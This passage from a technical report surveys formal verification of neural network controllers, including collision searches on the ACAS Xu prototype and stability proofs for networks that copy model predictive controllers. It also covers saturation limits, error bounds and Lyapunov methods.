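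For each network, the team grouped neighbouring table states with the same advisory into boxes, reducing more than 810,000 states to a median of about 71,000 boxes. The verification tool Marabou then searched each box for any point where the network's advisory differed from the table's. When it found one, the program cut the box into four and repeated the search, down to pieces about 5 percent as wide as the full range of each input. The score for a box was the share of its volume in which the network provably matched the table.

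The team left out five networks that should always output "clear of conflict" and checked a random 1 percent of the boxes for the other 45. On average, the networks matched the table in 97.7 percent of the volume. Forty-one matched it in more than 95 percent, but one matched it in only 67 percent. In one of the largest boxes, where the table always gives "clear of conflict", the network's output differed in a few small patches.

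These percentages may be too high or too low. The boxes leave out the borders between advisories, where the network and table are most likely to disagree. When the program reached its smallest piece and still found a wrong advisory, it counted the whole piece as a failure.

### From single decisions to whole encounters

A wrong advisory in a small region may do no harm if the next one corrects it a second later. To check this, Irfan and colleagues used forward reachability, which calculates every state that the aircraft could enter. They divided the possible positions and headings into 34.6 million cells and used ReluVal to determine every advisory that the network might give in each reachable cell. The program then moved the aircraft forward one second under each of those advisories and marked every cell they might enter, repeating this until vertical separation was lost. Marking whole cells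 overestimates the reachable set, so the absence of a collision in the set proves safety, but a collision in it may not be one that can actually happen. An earlier analysis with a coarser grid of 6.9 million cells was inconclusive.

With the ownship at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142, the analysis proved a separation of at least 1,000 feet. The networks that disagreed with the table in places were therefore still safe at these two speeds, provided the aircraft moved exactly as modelled. Irfan and colleagues also allowed small errors in the turn rates of both aircraft:

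| Turn-rate error allowed | Table, any starting height | Networks, any starting height | Table, same height | Networks, same height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°/s | 781 ft | 1,000 ft | 2,756 ft | 2,601 ft |
| 0.1°/s | 410 ft | 819 ft | 1,789 ft | 2,545 ft |
| 0.2°/s | 280 ft | 475 ft | 1,778 ft | 2,438 ft |
| 0.5°/s | Not given | Not given | 460 ft | 820 ft |

An error of 0.2 degrees per second in the turn rate, which adds up to 12 degrees of heading in a minute, is enough to remove the guarantee of 500 feet when the intruder may start at a different height. The figures are the separations that the method could prove, and the aircraft might stay further apart, so the larger figures for the networks don't establish that they are safer than the table. The article's list of turn rates gives strong turns as 3.5 degrees per second, although the advisory means 3. If that isn't a misprint, the proof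 is for an aircraft that turns faster than it should.

The opposite case is more worrying, because an encounter can end in a collision even when each advisory looks reasonable on its own. A property such as "if the intruder is ahead and approaching, command a turn" covers only one decision. It does not ensure that the turn takes the ownship far enough away or that a later advisory will not reverse it.

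### Tracing collisions backwards

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks from the Reluplex experiments avoid collisions over their full range of speeds. To make the task as easy as possible for the networks, they assumed that both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once.

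An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. The system fails if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Bak and Tran work backwards from the collisions, because following every possible start forwards would take a huge number of calculations, most of them for encounters in which the aircraft never come close.

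The method rounds the state before it enters the network, in steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. Every state in a cell then gets the same advisory, so the program needs to run the network only once per cell and does not need to analyse its neurons. The network's size and layer types make no difference.

Since only relative positions matter, the program can always place the intruder at the origin, flying east. It then divides the collision states by position (4 groups), the ownship's speed (11), the intruder's speed (12) and heading (240). It also divides them by the last advisory (5 possibilities) and by whether the aircraft stay at the same height or lose their vertical separation at the moment of collision (2). This gives 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 groups.

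For a group whose last advisory was strong right, the program works as follows:

1. It undoes one second of a strong right turn, which gives all the states the aircraft could have been in one second earlier. For a fixed turn rate this calculation is linear, so it is exact.
2. The advisory before that is unknown and determines which network was in use, so the program tries all five possibilities.
3. It runs the network on every rounded state in the set and keeps only those where the network really advises strong right.
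4. It repeats the procedure for the states that remain.

If no states remain, no encounter can lead to the group. If the program reaches a state more than 60,760 feet out, it has found a complete path to a collision in the rounded system. It then replays the encounter with the original network and unrounded inputs. If the replay doesn't end in a collision, the program makes the rounding finer and tries again.

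### Four encounters

The first attempt usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replay confirmed it in the original system. In one case, the ownship flew at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113, close to the speed of sound at sea level. The network commanded a continuous right turn from the moment the intruder came within range, but 56 seconds later the aircraft were only 309 feet apart. The network turned the wrong way, since paths calculated from Bak and Tran's starting figures show that a strong left turn through 90 degrees, begun at the same moment, would have kept the aircraft about 5,500 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help, but the existing range was sufficient in this case.

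In the second case, an intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship had already cleared the intruder's path. By the same kind of calculation, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if the ownship had kept flying straight. Instead, the network turned the ownship right, back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft came within 254 feet of each other. Average collision rates can hide such cases, because a system may prevent many collisions and still cause a few.

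In the third collision, the ownship flew much faster, at 964 feet per second, and the collision happened only when the aircraft started at different heights. In the fourth, the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second and the encounter lasted more than two and a half minutes. Near the end, the network switched from weak left to strong right just as the intruder crossed the line directly behind the ownship. There the input angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. The sXu networks of Irfan and colleagues receive the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side, which have no such jump.

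Random simulation can find some of these failures, but it is inefficient. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters at a constant relative height and found about 17 failures per 1.5 million. Another 150 million runs with changing relative height found about seven failures in total. The ownship never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those failures, so they were all far from the third case.

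The search does not show whether compression introduced these faults, because Bak and Tran do not report running the original table on the same encounters. The table may give the same advice in some of them. Comparing the table's advisory with the network's at each second would show which faults came from compression. The result also concerns an early prototype. Julian and colleagues later changed both the training and the networks, and the 2014 flight tests of ACAS Xu took place before any of this compression work.

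For an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved safety in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. They also proved it for speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, which is consistent with the result of Irfan and colleagues for two aircraft of similar speed. Both proofs apply to the system with rounded inputs, so the aircraft would also have to round its inputs. Both rule out collisions only at one-second intervals, so a strict guarantee would have to cover the moments in between.

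### Safety for unlimited time

A reachability proof usually covers a fixed number of steps. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a way to remove this limit, called VerSAILLE. The method starts from a control envelope, a set of rules defining which commands are safe in each state. Control engineers have already proved such envelopes safe for several kinds of machine, including aircraft. If the envelope allows every command the network chooses, the proof also applies to the network.

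Teuber and colleagues explain the idea with one car following another. Suppose the car is 30 metres behind, closing at 10 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its network chooses a new command every second. A simple envelope allows a command only if the car can still brake in time to avoid a collision after that second.

| Command | Gap after one second | Closing speed | Distance needed to brake | Allowed? |
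|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 20 m | 10 m/s | 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m | Yes |
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 18 m | 14 m/s | 14² / (2 × 5) = 19.6 m | No |

If the gap exceeds the braking distance now and the network picks an allowed command, the gap will still exceed it a second later. The same argument applies to every later second, so the verifier only has to examine single decisions, as Reluplex did. Here, though, the property comes from a proof about the motion, so satisfying it guarantees safety.

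The braking distance depends on the square of the speed, but most verification tools handle only linear conditions. The team's second method, Mosaic, replaces the curved limits with straight ones, passes the resulting linear problems to an existing tool, and checks any counterexample against the exact limits. When a counterexample is real, Mosaic finds the surrounding region in which the network behaves as a single linear formula. This lets it list all the regions where the network leaves the envelope.

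Teuber and colleagues applied both methods to networks for vertical collision avoidance, a related benchmark. They proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time. In others the networks were unsafe, and Mosaic listed every region of counterexamples. Engineers could use these regions to retrain the networks or to decide when a backup controller should take over. Leaving an envelope does not always lead to a collision, since the envelope may exclude some harmless commands. A replay, like those of Bak and Tran, can show which violations are dangerous.

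### Combining forward and backward analysis

Most tools for closed loops still work forwards. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of passing a set of states backwards through a network. Bak and Tran avoided the problem by rounding the network's inputs, but the number of cells grows quickly with each additional input.

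FaBRIC computes backward sets without such a grid and combines them with forward sets. Combining them can make a proof easier because the errors in a reachable set tend to grow with every step. For example, if no state the system can enter in its first ten steps could lead to a collision ten steps later, there is no collision at step 20, and neither calculation has to cover more than ten steps.

The method also allows for disturbances. To prove that the system avoids a collision, the backward calculation must include every state from which some disturbance could cause one, so it may overestimate this set but never underestimate it. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the calculation must include only states that reach it whatever the disturbance. Akinwande and colleagues report large improvements over earlier backward methods. Like other reachability tools, FaBRIC analyzes a fixed number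 of steps, so its guarantee covers less time than VerSAILLE's.

Engineers still have to decide which disturbances to include in a proof. Bak and Tran left out sensor noise, delayed responses and intruders that turn, all of which a real system must handle. No proof can cover every possible motion, because an intruder that is faster than the ownship and steers towards it can always force a collision. Any guarantee therefore holds only while the intruder stays within assumed limits on how it flies.

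## Networks that copy a model predictive controller

The ACAS Xu prototype looked up its advice in a precomputed table, whereas a model predictive controller (MPC) usually computes each command by solving an optimisation problem at every time step. Engineers train networks to produce the same commands faster. An MPC keeps its commands within real limits, so its response curve is flat where a command stays at a limit. A faithful copy has the same flat stretches, and an inspector has to distinguish them from false limits.

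An MPC contains a model of the plant, a list of limits, and a cost that grows with the distance from the target and the size of the commands. A predictive cruise control might plan the throttle for the next ten seconds in one-second steps, choosing the cheapest plan that keeps the throttle and the speed within their limits. It carries out only the first second of the plan, then measures the speed again and makes a new ten-second plan. For a plant with one measurement x and a target of zero, it chooses the commands u₀ to u₉ that minimise

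q · (x₀² + … + x₉²) + r · (u₀² + … + u₉²) + p · x₁₀²

where q, r and p are weights that the designer sets, and the model predicts each x from the previous x and u.

Solving the MPC optimization problem can take longer than one time step when the controlled system is fast, such as a drone or a power converter. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) describes an older method for linear plants, in which engineers solve the problem in advance for every state. The solution divides the states into regions, each with its own linear formula, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables and limits. A trained network needs much less memory and computation. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, and a large enough one can represent such an MPC exactly, although training may not find the right weights.

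### Correct plateaus and false ones

Consider a machine whose speed v grows by 5 percent per step when left alone:

v(next) = 1.05v + 0.1u

The command u must stay between −1 and 1, and the target speed is zero. For simplicity, suppose the teacher plans only one step ahead and minimises 100 · v(next)² + u². Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −5.25v, which reaches the limit at v = 0.19. At every higher speed the teacher commands −1, and this plateau is correct.

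The speed falls only if the braking command is larger than half the speed. At v = 2, full braking only holds the speed steady, since 1.05 × 2 − 0.1 = 2, so no controller can reduce the speed from there. The table compares four possible copies at positive speeds.

| Copy | Command | Recovers from speeds below |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −5.25v, then flat at −1 from v = 0.19 | 2 |
| Weak | −5.25v, then flat at −0.6 from v = 0.11 | 1.2 |
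| Late | −2v, then flat at −1 from v = 0.5 | 2, but more slowly |
| Fading | Exact up to v = 1.5, then weakens steadily to −0.7 at v = 1.7 and stays there | 1.625 |

The weak copy has a false limit. An inspector who compared only the strongest commands would catch it but would miss the late and fading copies, which both reach −1. The inspector therefore also needs to compare the states in which each controller is at its limit. A program can run both controllers on many states and list those where only one of them is at its limit. If only the teacher is at its limit, the network may have a false limit, reach the real one too late or leave it too early.

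A plateau below the actuator's limit can also be correct. Suppose a predictive cruise control has a speed cap of 50 km/h and the car is doing 48. If the driver sets a target above 50, the controller still opens the throttle only far enough to reach 50, so the command plotted against the target levels off well below full throttle. The throttle's data sheet would not explain this plateau, but the solver output from the teacher's optimisation can show that the speed cap determined the command.

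### Calculating the largest gap

Mixed-integer programming can find the largest gap between network and teacher over a whole region, including gaps that fall between sampled states. It is a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, in this case 0 or 1. For a ReLU neuron with input z and output f, the usual encoding adds a switch d:

f ≥ 0, f ≥ z, f ≤ h · d, f ≤ z − l · (1 − d)

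Here l is a negative lower bound on z and h is a positive upper bound, and bound propagation can compute both. When d = 1, the second and fourth conditions force f to equal z. When d = 0, the first and third force f to be zero.

Engineers can encode the teacher in a similar way. At the optimum, each limit in the MPC problem is either reached or has no influence on the solution, and another switch records which. The solver searches for the state and switch settings that make the network's command differ most from the teacher's. It splits the problem into cases and discards those that cannot contain a larger gap than the largest found so far. It also returns the state where the gap occurs, so an engineer can check whether the network's command has levelled off there.

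Fabiani and Goulart use two such programs, one for the worst-case error and one for how fast the error can change from state to state. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, apply the idea to a wider range of controllers, so the copy can be a simplified MPC as well as a neural network. They also calculate an inner and an outer approximation of the copy's stability region, and the gap between the two shows how much of the region remains uncertain. Their Python toolbox is open source.

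### How the teacher's stability carries over

The network's command equals the teacher's command plus an error, so the loop with the network behaves like the loop with the teacher under a disturbance. If the teacher can tolerate every disturbance of that size, it does not matter how the network produced the error.

If the worst-case error in the example is E, the network brakes with at least 1 − E when the teacher commands −1, so the speed falls whenever v is below 2 · (1 − E). Near the target, the teacher multiplies the speed by 1.05 − 0.525 = 0.525 at each step, and the error adds at most 0.1E. The speed therefore ends up within 0.1E / (1 − 0.525), or about 0.21E, of zero.

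| Copy | Worst-case error | Guaranteed to recover below | Actually recovers below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Late | 0.62 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Fading | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.625 |

The guarantee is exact for the weak copy because the false limit always removes as much braking as the bound allows. The late copy has the largest error, but it occurs around v = 0.19, where there is plenty of braking to spare. A large worst-case error is therefore a reason to check where it occurs.

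A bound on the error is not enough to prove that the speed converges to exactly zero. The error must also be zero at the target and grow slowly around it. In the example, it must grow by less than 4.75 per unit of speed, since 0.525 + 0.1 × 4.75 = 1. The late copy's error grows by 3.25 per unit of speed, so its speed converges to zero.

Fabiani and Goulart prove the general version for linear plants. If the worst-case error is below one threshold, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target. If the error's rate of change is also below a second threshold in the region where the teacher's limits have no effect, and the neighbourhood lies inside that region, the state converges to the target itself. A designer can raise the first threshold by accepting a slower guaranteed convergence. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Some networks in their example of coupled oscillators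 exceeded the second threshold, and Fabiani and Goulart note that such networks may still work well.

### A teacher that leaves room for error

Engineers can design the teacher to tolerate a larger error in the network's copy. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues choose an allowed error in advance and tighten the teacher's limits to make room for it. With an allowed error of 0.1 and an actuator range of −1 to 1, the teacher keeps its commands between −0.9 and 0.9. It plans later steps under even tighter limits because errors build up over the plan.

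A faithful copy of this teacher levels off at about 0.9. An inspector with only the actuator's data sheet would mistake this for a false limit, so the designers need to record the reserve in the specification. The reserve also lowers the highest speed from which the system can recover, in the example from 2 to 1.8. An error of 0.1 in the wrong direction lowers it further, to 1.6.

Fabiani and Goulart say an advantage of their method is that it needs no tightening, which they say may degrade performance. Hertneck and colleagues argue that without a specially designed teacher, the permitted error is typically too small for a network to achieve. They may disagree partly because Fabiani and Goulart study linear plants, for which they found that the error could be made very small in practice, while Hertneck and colleagues also cover nonlinear plants.

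### Validation by random trials

Hertneck and colleagues check the error statistically. They draw a starting state at random, let the network control the simulated plant, and compare its command with the teacher's at every step. The trial ends when the state is close enough to the target for a simple backup controller to take over safely. It succeeds only if the network's error stayed within the allowed limit throughout. They count whole trials rather than single steps because successive states in a trial depend on each other, whereas trials with separately drawn starts are independent.

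Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of successes in a sample is likely to be from the true probability. For p trials,

P(the two differ by ε or more) ≤ 2 · e^(−2pε²)

An engineer who only wants to know how bad the network might be needs one side of this, so the factor 2 disappears. For 99 percent confidence, set e^(−2pε²) to 0.01. With 100,000 trials,

ε = √(ln 100 / 200,000) = 0.0048

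If all 100,000 trials succeed, the failure rate is at most about 0.48 percent, with 99 percent confidence. The two-sided formula that Hertneck and colleagues use gives 0.51 percent.

Hoeffding's inequality also works when some trials fail, so its bound is loose when none do. If the failure rate were f, the chance of 100,000 successes would be (1 − f)^100,000, which falls to 1 percent at f = 0.0046 percent. This direct calculation gives a bound about a hundred times tighter.

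Both figures hold only for starts drawn from the same distribution. Suppose the starting speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. A starting speed above 1.5 in magnitude is then more than five standard deviations from the mean, and there is about a 94 percent chance that 100,000 trials would include none. The fading copy would then pass and the stated bound would be true, even though the copy fails from every speed above 1.625. Drawing starts evenly from the whole permitted range would quickly expose the failure.

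Whether the weak copy passes also depends on how success is defined. If a trial only had to end at the target, the copy would pass every test that started below a speed of 1.2. With an allowed error of 0.1, it fails as soon as the speed exceeds 0.13, because the teacher then commands more than 0.7. Hertneck and colleagues' criterion can therefore reveal a false limit even in trials that end at the target.

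*Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) uses the same inequality for another kind of predictive controller, but by default it gives each trial half a point for stability and half a point for respecting the limits. If 90 percent of trials met both conditions and the other 10 percent respected the limits but were unstable, the score would be 95 percent. An engineer who wants a guarantee of both should count only the trials that meet both.

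Random trials work for any type of network and for nonlinear plants. Mixed-integer programming is harder to scale, but it covers every state in the region, including those that random sampling would almost always miss.

### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

Another kind of proof uses the network and the plant directly, without a teacher. It requires finding a Lyapunov function, a formula V that assigns a number to every state. V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. For a pendulum slowed by friction, a natural candidate is its energy, which keeps falling until the pendulum hangs still.

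The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the target. In the speed example, V = v² falls whenever the speed moves closer to zero. With the exact copy, V falls at every speed between −2 and 2, so that range is the region of attraction. With the weak copy, the region is only −1.2 to 1.2, assuming the copy is equally weak in both directions. A false limit can therefore shrink the region of attraction without causing any failure inside it.

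A falling V is not enough on its own. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, give the example of a state that doubles at every step, with

V = (x − 2)² · (x + 2)² / 5

When x goes from 0.25 to 0.5, V falls from 3.10 to 2.81, although the state is moving away from the target. This happens because V has a peak at zero, where it should be lowest. The proof must also show that the state cannot leave the region in which V falls. The usual way to show this is to take all states where V is below some constant c. If V falls at all of them, it stays below c, and the state stays in this set.

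Engineers can also use mixed-integer programming to search for a Lyapunov function. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), the controller and the Lyapunov function are both neural networks. A solver either proves that the function meets the Lyapunov conditions or returns a state that violates them, and training then uses that state to improve both networks. The method worked on a pendulum and on simulated quadrotors, but two runs on the simpler quadrotor hit the six-hour time limit.

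### A copy with ten hidden neurons

Detailleur and colleagues tested their own method on a network that copies an MPC. The plant has two state variables:

x₁(next) = x₁ + 0.1x₂

x₂(next) = 1.05x₂ + 0.1u

The second equation is the one in the speed example, so no controller can recover once |x₂| reaches 2. The teacher planned ten steps ahead and allowed for errors of up to 0.1 in the network's command. The team trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons each on 62,500 of the teacher's commands.

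They then changed the network in two ways. A trained network rarely outputs exactly zero at the target. In the speed example, a constant bias of 0.05 would make the exact copy settle at v = 0.011. The team therefore adjusted the weights and constants of the output layer, by as little as possible, until the output at the target was zero. They also added two ReLU neurons to keep the command between −1 and 1. For a command u, two neurons can do this with

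ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1

This is the two-neuron controller from earlier in the report, with 1 in place of 3. Its flat ends match a real limit of the plant, whereas those of the earlier controller were a defect.

The proof uses polynomials that are sums of squares and so can never be negative, such as x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1. The method can describe each ReLU neuron with input z and output y exactly, using the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y · (y − z) = 0. An optimiser searches for a V whose decrease it can write as a sum of squares plus terms that account for the network and the plant. The procedure starts with a small region around the target, then alternately enlarges and reshapes it. It stopped in its seventh round, when the solver could not make further progress within its numerical tolerance.

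The result proves that the loop is stable and gives a verified part of its region of attraction. Detailleur and colleagues compared this part with the feasible set of the teacher MPC, the states from which the MPC can find a plan that obeys all its limits. The verified region was smaller overall but included some states outside the feasible set. From those states, the network still brings the plant to the target even though the MPC can't find a plan. This is possible because the MPC's plans must keep a reserve and finish within ten steps, which the plant doesn't need to do to reach the target. Detailleur and colleagues think the shape of the verified region mostly reflects the starting region they gave the optimiser.

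The network may still work in states outside the smaller region. The optimiser searched only certain polynomials, so it may have missed part of the true region. Running both controllers from the unverified states would show whether the network does worse there.

The two added neurons cap the command at 1 but do not ensure that the network ever uses its full range. If the network's output levelled off at 0.8, they would pass it on unchanged. The stability proof rules out a ceiling below about 0.5 but is consistent with a false limit at 0.8. According to the published formula for the verified region, x₂ reaches about 1.1 at the region's edge, and to slow the plant from there, the network must at some point command a little more than 0.5. Detailleur and colleagues do not report where the network and the teacher saturate. They assumed the error bound of 0.1 when designing the teacher and did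 not measure it on the trained network. Their proof does not depend on that bound, but a mixed-integer calculation of the real error would help to settle whether the copy has a false limit.

This type of proof remains difficult to scale to larger networks. Earlier work handled up to several hundred neurons, according to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025), which leaves larger networks to future research.

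### Limits built in on purpose

Building the actuator's limit into the network makes the stability proof simpler and more realistic. The analysis then covers the commands the machine will actually carry out, and it holds for any weights that training might produce. Without the limit, the network might command 3 when the actuator can deliver only 1, and a proof that used the 3 would describe a loop that cannot exist.

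In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) do this with a scaled tanh at the output, which they call hard saturation. They train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together, without a teacher, using a plant model identified from recordings. A solver then searches a bounded region for any state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. Close to the target, V and its decrease are both nearly zero, and the solver is too conservative to give an answer, so Hu and colleagues prove stability there separately with a linear approximation.

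Tanh approaches its limit gradually. In the speed example, a controller with u = −tanh(5.25v) commands −0.76 at v = 0.19, where the teacher commands −1. This shortfall occurs mostly at moderate speeds and disappears at high speeds, so the controller can still recover from almost the whole range below 2. But the worst-case error of 0.24 would reduce the guarantee based on the teacher to speeds below 1.52. Two ReLU neurons avoid the shortfall because their combined output reaches the limit at a sharp corner.

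The cost can be more serious if the limit is lower than the load the actuator has to overcome. Calme, Salley and colleagues (2026), in *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform*, built a controller for a rocket nozzle mount that two motors tilt. Each motor's command is

u = −k · tanh(ν · s) − (network's output)

where s combines the tracking error with its rate of change, and k and ν are gains. The first term replaces the proportional and derivative terms of a PID controller and never exceeds k. The network supplies the integral action by adjusting its weights during operation. A separate restoring term keeps those weights bounded, at the price of a possible small standing error.

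The Lyapunov function V contains the logarithm of cosh(ν · s), whose slope is proportional to tanh(ν · s) and therefore stays bounded however large the error becomes. In the proof, V falls as long as k · |tanh(ν · s)| is larger than the disturbance the network fails to cancel. Since tanh stays below 1, this is possible only if k exceeds that disturbance. With k = 5 and a remaining disturbance of 4, V falls once ν · s is above 1.1. With a disturbance of 6, the condition never holds, so the proof does not show that V falls.

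On a test rig, the controller tracked its target better than a conventional PID controller, and adapting the weights reduced the tracking error by 10 percent without extra control effort. However, the design switches the network off when s is large, leaving only the tanh term to overcome gravity and friction. An engineer should compare k with the largest load expected in that situation, because too small a value would act as a false limit even though the designer chose it deliberately.
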